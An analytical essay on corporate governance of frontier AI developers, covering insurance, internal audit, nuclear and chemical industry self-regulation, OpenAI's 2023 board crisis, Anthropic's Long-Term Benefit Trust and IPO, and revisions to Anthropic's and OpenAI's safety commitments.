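An insurer could make a company respond to the threat of a lawsuit much earlier. It can charge a careless company more, inspect its safeguards, refuse to cover it, or leave it to pay the first part of any loss. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care because someone else will pay. Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI safer overall, but probably only if the government required developers to buy cover for catastrophes. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together, so that each would pay for the others' mistakes. Trout works for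 a company that insures AI risks, although he says it did not fund this research. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot set a price until the law says clearly who is liable. Insurance, which supposedly makes regulation unnecessary, would then depend on government both to require cover and to clarify liability.

Employees can act without waiting for a court. Skilled researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work at a competitor, so a developer with a reputation for recklessness may struggle to keep them. But when a worried researcher resigns, as Mrinank Sharma did from Anthropic, the company loses someone who might have objected to the next decision.

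Reputation has a similar weakness. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. If an accident at one developer makes people distrust all of them, the industry's good reputation is a public good, and the careless company bears only part of the harm from damaging it.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

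Some scholars accept that companies will make many of these decisions and want to improve how they make them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford recommends that developers adopt internal audit, which is already common in banking. An internal audit team would check whether a company's risk management works. It would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management.

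Internal audit is the last of the three lines of defence, a framework that divides responsibility for risk within a company. In a frontier developer, the first line would be the teams that build and sell the models, who are responsible for managing the risks they create. The second line would be specialists, such as a safety or security team, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. Internal audit would take no part in building or securing the models, and would tell the directors whether the other two lines were doing their jobs. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the framework to AI companies.

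Before OpenAI's test went wrong, for example, an internal auditor could have asked who must be told when a responder links suspicious activity to an experiment, and whether that person can stop the test. The auditor could have noticed the gap in the procedure and reported it to the board without having to spot the attack. Schuett also suggests that employees could take their concerns to the auditors, which would give a worried researcher an alternative to resigning.

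He acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that the arrangement depends on people who can recognise a bad practice. The studies he cites from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. An accountant also knows what a false invoice looks like, while experts still disagree about how to test for many dangerous AI capabilities.

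*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including how much secret technical information auditors should see and how often they should report. Outside contractors would be more independent than employees, but using them would expose the company's secrets to more people. The paper argues that internal audit would also help companies meet the European Union's code of practice. Better internal governance therefore need not compete with regulation, and Schuett calls it an obvious first step that might not be enough.

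An auditor who reports to the board is powerless if the board ignores the report. Two older industries show what happens when companies also agree to monitor one another.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from that idea and described INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

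The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more preparing and discussing their report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it did not lose its experts to the companies they inspected.

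INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that one executive called the method "management by embarrassment". The method also changed what executives paid attention to. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan, but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

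INPO kept its reports secret deliberately. At first it sent them to the whole industry, but Taylor and Wolak quote Rees's finding that the inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about the consequences. Once only the plant's owner received the full report, the inspectors criticized plants more frankly. This suggests that confidentiality can improve safety, although it also prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors are doing their job.

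Plants faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to plants with better grades, and it expected every owner to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, adds that utilities had reason to watch one another because reactor owners in effect insured each other under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents.

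INPO's best-known success needed the government's help. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found workers asleep on the job. More than two years of further inspections, letters and a private meeting with the chief executive did not solve them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, then ordered the plant to shut. When its owner submitted a plan to reopen, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several of the owner's top managers lost their jobs in 1988. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO had persuaded other companies to close plants or delay opening them.

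American reactors became safer and more reliable. Emergency shutdowns became rarer, and the plants' output rose from less than half of their capacity in the early 1970s to 91% in 2010. INPO was not the only cause, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also changed its oversight and experienced operators took over more plants. Taylor and Wolak add that many utilities sold electricity at regulated prices, so they had little to gain from running an unsafe reactor. They warn that this was changing. In an open market, a reactor that produced power for about $15 per megawatt-hour could sell it for up to $3,000 during a shortage, which gave its owner a strong reason to postpone a repair.

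### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and in 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. One of the association's directors described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and nobody from outside had to check.

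King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The number of those firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were large companies and owned about a third of the facilities.

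King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit, given its size and what it made, and calculated:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

They put the result on a common scale and averaged it across each firm's facilities, giving more weight to the larger ones. A firm counted as improved if its score fell from one year to the next. They then compared the improvement of members and non-members, adjusting for differences such as firms' size and how well known they were.

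Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this stricter analysis relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. The study found no sign that the programme improved its members' performance, though it doesn't prove that membership made them worse.

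The comparison with non-members was essential because the industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and a trade association could easily have presented that as proof that its programme worked. The study measured only emissions, though, and Responsible Care may have helped with other things, such as preparing for accidents.

King and Lenox suspected that some firms joined for protection, because membership made a polluter look like everyone else and nobody could tell the difference without an inspector. The National Commission cites a more favourable analysis, which credits the programme's success to executives who pressed their peers to follow the codes. Both industries used peer pressure, but nuclear executives saw grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks at the plant, while chemical executives relied on what each company reported about itself.

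The industry later accepted some of this criticism. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), its representative said that a new management system had replaced the codes and that members now had to join a security programme with outside verification. King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes need a threat from regulators or campaign groups, and a clear and impartial way to check who complies.

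### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| Condition | Nuclear power under INPO | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | All 26 utilities | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | Five leading American developers, but not their Chinese rivals |
| Inspection | Every two years, by INPO | Self-assessment | Mostly voluntary |
| Competition | Limited by price regulation | Strong | Strong |
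| Penalty for leaving | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of association membership | Mainly bad publicity |
| Public authority behind the scheme | An agency that could close a plant | Pollution law, but no agency enforcing the codes | No general licensing of models in the United States |

The small number of companies is the most encouraging similarity with nuclear power. Five chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stopped cooperating. The companies also have plenty of experts to lend to a shared inspectorate.

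AI developers probably fear sharing one another's fate less than nuclear utilities did. Electricity can come from coal or gas, so American utilities could imagine the public giving up nuclear power altogether. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks had less to fear because people considered finance essential. If governments come to see frontier AI as essential to their economies or armed forces, a developer may reasonably expect an accident to bring tighter rules, but not the end of the industry.

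Competition would also make it harder for AI developers to inspect each other. An engineer from one utility could inspect another's reactor without threatening its business, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see the secrets of OpenAI's closest rival. The National Commission raised the same concern about oil companies, which also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. Permanent inspectors who work for none of the developers would avoid much of this problem, if the institute could pay them enough.

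Developers could set up such an institute without waiting for Congress. They would find it harder to supply an agency that could shut down a company that ignored its peers, which is what made the difference at Peach Bottom. American investment banks tried to manage without that kind of backing in 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest of them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The Commission's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

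## Whether a board or trust can overrule a chief executive

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within five days he was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. No court had ruled against them, and no investor had the votes to overrule them. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but that was not enough to make the dismissal last.

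### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft and the other investors in the subsidiary elected none of the nonprofit's six directors, who could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Altman presented this as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that people should not trust any one person with this technology and that the board's power to fire him was important.

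On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four directors who voted for it were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023), but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day, and three others followed, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

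Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to reinstate Altman. On Sunday the board instead replaced Murati, who was trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees published a letter warning that they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo,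 the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman gave up his board seat for the time being and agreed to an investigation.

The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares had good reason to sign the letter even if she had no opinion about Altman's honesty. Nobody knows how many of the 700 signers would have moved to Microsoft.

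The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. After reading more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter, however, write that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the full report. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

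### Why the dismissal failed

Many critics of self-governance think the board's lawful check on Altman failed because of money. Microsoft had no vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and could afford to employ everyone who worked there. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws lessons from the episode for companies that want to restrain the profit motive. The main one, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, is that if Microsoft had hired Altman and his team, it would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying OpenAI's shareholders. A company can write strict limits into its charter, but its employees can take their knowledge to a company that has no such limits.

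The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had earlier described a similar process, which they called amoral drift. A company that gives up profit for ethical reasons is worth more to a buyer who would not, so such a buyer can offer the owners a price they find hard to refuse. Over time, ethical companies pass to less ethical owners. Microsoft could have had the same effect on OpenAI in a week by offering its employees jobs.

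The directors' critics instead blame the directors for acting badly and explaining themselves poorly. The directors accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving an example, and told their largest investor only minutes before the public. They had not found a successor who supported the decision, and one of the four directors behind it withdrew his support within three days. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the other directors, and that much of its evidence came from Murati. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

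Toner defended the secrecy on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman would have tried to stop the directors if he had known their plan. She also said that he had withheld information from the board for years and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had a weak case partly because Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise, controlled what they knew.

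The two explanations are compatible. A better-prepared board could have given reasons and perhaps kept more of the staff, but it would still have faced a partner with jobs to offer and employees who stood to lose a great deal of money. The revolt was also a check on four directors whom nobody outside the board had chosen, and it would have corrected a real mistake if they had made one. But it was a poor substitute for a safety check, because the employees were protecting their own interests and the company's, and the people who might be harmed by a future model had no part in it.

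Fried and Reiter argue that "self-appointed mission guardians", their term for people like OpenAI's directors, may do too much as well as too little. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

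Fried and Reiter suggest that the same happened at OpenAI, because Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies and OpenAI may have become less safe. That is possible, but nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had not fired Altman. Two failures are also weak evidence about guardians in general, though they do show that a guardian can weaken the cause it was meant to protect by starting a fight it cannot win.

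### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that its nonprofit give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials supervise charities under state law, which gave them a say over the nonprofit's assets. The restructuring closed in October 2025 with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still in control. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and it can receive more shares if their price rises more than tenfold in 15 years.

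The Foundation can choose directors and veto major transactions. Its safety committee's power to halt releases may matter more in a dispute, because halting a release is much less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. Employees who would resign over a dismissal might accept a three-month delay. OpenAI's employees are not known to have revolted over the two delays the committee formally requested.

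The attorneys general also addressed some of the weaknesses seen in 2023. Directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, so a shareholder who sued over a halted release would have a weak case. Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, which should help him learn about a problem before it becomes public.

None of these conditions would stop a mass departure. If the Foundation dismissed Altman again, an attorney general could confirm its right to do so but could not make employees stay. Fried and Reiter also conclude that the restructuring did little to prevent a repeat of 2023, although their main concern is the danger to investors.

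Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its mission, breached a charitable trust (an obligation to use donated money for its charitable purpose) and enriched itself unjustly. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

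The court therefore decided nothing about the mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI won the case but cannot cite the verdict as proof that it kept its promises. Musk, who owns a competitor, had missed a three-year deadline to sue, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). The case shows the risk of relying on donors to enforce a charity's purpose. A company can move away from its mission in small steps, and the deadline may pass before a donor is sure this has happened.

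### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In October 2026 it had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four became known for work on AI safety.

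The trust's power comes from a special share, Class T, which pays no dividends and lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. That power grew in stages based on time and how much money Anthropic had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust elects four of them.

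If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would. All four would have to agree if the other three directors opposed the dismissal. In early October, those three were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. One of the trust's four seats was still vacant, so the vote would have ended 3–3 and Amodei could have broken the tie, unless his conflict of interest kept him out of the vote.

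The trust has elected directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director or of its directors overruling Amodei. He and the trustees may agree, they may settle their differences in private, or the trustees may be reluctant to confront him. The trust's independence has not yet been tested in a public disagreement.

### Who can overrule the trust

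The designers of Anthropic's trust included a failsafe, as they described it, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" because stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They expect this to deter trustees from starting a fight like the one at OpenAI, and to let investors remove the trustees if they start one anyway.

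Letting stockholders overrule a trust reassures investors but should worry everyone else, because a trust that stockholders can abolish may not be able to resist them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this objection early. The terms are also hard to check. An earlier version of the company's charter required stockholders to reach a set voting threshold before changing the trust, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. By October 2026, loops had found no provision in the charter that let stockholders overrule the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

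The November listing changed who could overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes Class E shares that let employees other than the founders vote only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, those matters presumably include the trust's future. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders decide how their special share votes.

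The trust would probably lose if most of the founders and employees sided with Amodei. In 2023, about 91% of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. They had to threaten to resign because they had no vote, but Anthropic's employees might be able to defeat the trust without making that threat. One argument for this arrangement is that it would let the company correct a foolish decision without falling apart. But it also makes the trust weakest when employees back the chief executive, which is the situation in which OpenAI's board failed.

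The founders' majority protects Anthropic from its new shareholders, even though Amodei's own stake is small. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that he reportedly owned only about 2% of the company. The trust's share does not expire. Once most founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor who bought many shares could not replace the whole board at once.

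KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also describes two of Anthropic's board committees. In October, the members of the safety and risk committee were two of the directors elected by the trust. But the nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, which gives a senior executive a role in choosing the people who supervise executives. Anthropic can put her on it because the trust elects a majority of the board, so Nasdaq's rules treat the company as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee.

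Large suppliers may have more influence than their voting rights give them. Google and Anthropic's other business partners mainly hold shares without votes, and Microsoft didn't have a vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. But Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the listing and could still provide another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock.

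Tallarita predicted that a company with a commitment without loopholes to put safety above profit would raise less money than rivals with vaguer promises. Anthropic's record share sale is weak evidence against this, because investors bought into a company whose trust can be overruled. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Investors may have paid so much because they don't expect the commitment to cost them much.

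### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them with directors who would rehire him. In 2025 he owned roughly 13% of the company's shares but held about 61% of the votes, because each of his special shares carries ten votes. Meta has no trust or foundation that could overrule him. CNBC later reported that xAI, which started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped that status in 2024. Musk now controls xAI through SpaceX.

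Founder control can help safety. Shareholders who want faster growth cannot force Zuckerberg or Musk to release a model, so either could delay one for a year and keep his job. But nobody inside the company can overrule him if he releases a model too soon. Anthropic's founders have a similar protection from shareholders, but Amodei needs at least three of the other six founders to agree before he can use it.

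Google DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have limited Google's control over their research, and Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Alphabet can therefore replace the head of its AI unit without much difficulty, but no separate body protects the unit's mission.

### What an internal check needs

The power to remove a chief executive works only if the people who hold it do not depend on him, and if neither he nor his allies can remove them first. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, and Anthropic's trust has a weaker version of that power. Meta's board also has it, but Zuckerberg can call a shareholder vote and replace the directors before they use it.

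Directors also need information that the chief executive doesn't control. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's board at the time relied on a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, to tell it about dangerous models. But the chief executive appointed the group's members, who served for only a year and had no protection against dismissal. If testers found a danger that the group didn't consider a real problem, the group could recommend doing nothing.

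Caputo proposes giving safety staff some of the independence that the Federal Reserve has from the president. The board would have to approve their appointment, the chief executive could not dismiss them at will, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. They could then tell the board that a model was too dangerous without risking their jobs. Caputo admits that this would slow the company down and that the company would still need outside regulation. A more practical difficulty is that safety staff often own shares, and a researcher whose savings depend on the next release is not fully independent even if nobody can fire her.

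Finally, the company must be able to survive losing most of its staff. Otherwise the staff, or a rival that offers to hire them, can overrule any board. Judging by public evidence, no company meets all four conditions.

| Company | Removal power | Information | Independent safety staff | Surviving a mass departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong in law, but the two boards largely overlap | Partial: the safety committee's chair observes the company's board | Weak | Weak: the threat succeeded in 2023 |
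| Anthropic | Partial: the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust | Partial: a board committee covers safety and risk | Weak | Weak: depends on a small number of researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Strong over the unit's head, weak over Alphabet's founders | Partial: Alphabet can inspect its own unit | Weak | Fairly strong: Alphabet has other large businesses |
| Meta | None that Zuckerberg cannot reverse | Depends largely on Zuckerberg's managers | Weak | Fairly strong: advertising pays the bills |
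| xAI | None that works against Musk | Depends largely on Musk's managers | Weak | Partial: SpaceX has other businesses, but relies on Musk |

The companies that could best survive a mass departure of staff have no separate body that might cause one by overruling the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have built the most elaborate checks, but almost all of their value depends on people who could resign at any time. A larger cash reserve and a successor chosen in advance would help them withstand a mass departure. Legal restrictions would help less, because California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and an agreement between two companies not to hire each other's staff can break antitrust law.

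The law professors Fan and Nguyen, who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law should require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would stop a company from abolishing its committee. At a company like Meta, though, the founder could still replace the directors on the committee, so the law would also have to protect them from removal.

Tallarita doubts that any such design would be enough. Corporate governance deals with unexpected events by giving someone the final say over the company's assets, but that doesn't help if the asset is an AI system nobody can switch off. He wants companies to keep experimenting, for example with directors from more varied backgrounds. But Hinks (2023) reports in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* that Tallarita considers public governance of these risks "inevitable".

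Public rules also still apply when employees move between companies, an advantage that does not depend on how dangerous AI becomes. If 700 people had moved from OpenAI to Microsoft in 2023, the nonprofit's charter would not have applied to their work there, but a law on frontier models would have applied at both companies.

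## Whether companies keep safety commitments that cost them

Frontier developers have made many safety promises that no law required. Outsiders can learn little about a company from a promise until keeping it would hurt the business, for example by delaying a model's release until months after a rival's. The company can then keep the promise, break it, or rewrite it. Rewriting it is usually easiest because the company owns the document.

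### Why two companies might both drop a safeguard

Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model, and each has promised a safeguard that costs $2 billion, mostly in delay. If only one company drops the safeguard, it reaches customers first and takes $3 billion in sales from the other. Dropping the safeguard also makes an accident more likely. An accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so every dropped safeguard costs each company $3 billion on average.

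| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A earns $8 billion, B earns $8 billion | A earns $2 billion, B earns $10 billion |
| A drops it | A earns $10 billion, B earns $2 billion | A earns $4 billion, B earns $4 billion |

If B keeps its safeguard, A earns $10 billion by dropping its own and $8 billion by keeping it. If B drops its safeguard, A earns $4 billion by dropping its own and $2 billion by keeping it. A is $2 billion better off dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop it and earn $4 billion each, when they could have earned $8 billion each by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, and the table leaves out the harm to outsiders.

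More generally, a company that looks only at this year's profit will drop a safeguard when:

s + g > h

Here s is the cost of the safeguard, g is the value of the sales at stake, and h is the loss the company itself expects from the extra risk. In the example, s + g is $5 billion and h is $3 billion, so the company expects to gain $2 billion by dropping the safeguard. If it came to fear an accident more and h rose to $6 billion, it would expect to lose $1 billion by dropping the safeguard and would keep its promise. A fine of more than $2 billion would have the same effect.

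Real companies also compete year after year. If A drops its safeguard and B permanently drops its own in response, A gains $2 billion once and then loses $4 billion every year. The threat of that loss can keep both companies to their promises, but only if B can see what A has done. Keeping promises is harder to sustain among five companies, because one company dropping its safeguard can give the other four a reason to do the same.

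If this account is right, we would expect companies to keep promises that are easy to keep. As competition grows, we would expect them to loosen the harder ones or make them depend on what rivals do. We would also expect companies to become more careful after an accident.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build models that it could not yet protect, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

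Anthropic's policy allowed an exception to the pause commitment in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

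Anthropic kept to its safety policy when the cost was moderate. In May 2025 it activated the policy's third-level safeguards, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it later said their cost had been reasonable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the pledge. It commits the company to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

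In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic now promises to keep the safeguard if B keeps it or if B has no model to sell. It doesn't promise to delay if B drops the safeguard, so its commitment doesn't cover the most important case, a close race with one careless rival.

Anthropic's explanation closely matches the table. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

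Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop the world's most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

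These are respectable reasons to think the 2023 pledge was a mistake, but they are less comforting to anyone who had relied on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that it was binding.

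In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he gave it credit for doing so openly and not right before a release. He considered this more honest than quietly breaking the old rules later.

The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports on its most capable models. Anthropic also promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. Outsiders can therefore learn more about Anthropic's decisions than before, but they have fewer fixed limits to hold it to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the new version the policy's most significant update so far. By July the policy had reached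 version 3.4, which still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the company's safeguards partly dependent on its rivals. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

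The argument for the clause is that an attacker needs only one model. If a rival already sells one that will help design a weapon, a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents little harm and still hinders honest biologists. But a second unguarded model adds risk, because it may be better at the task and would still be available if the authorities persuaded the rival to withdraw its own.

OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions. The promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on some scale and a careless competitor's scored 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still keep that promise. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a drop, and whether that condition is met depends on a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it.

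Unlike Anthropic's revision, OpenAI's clause lets the company weaken protections it already has, though OpenAI would break its own framework if it used the clause in secret. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that the company has lowered any of them.

### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

Checking whether companies keep their promises is much harder than spotting a change in wording. The best systematic attempt covers the commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Nine more companies, not including xAI, had signed by July 2024.

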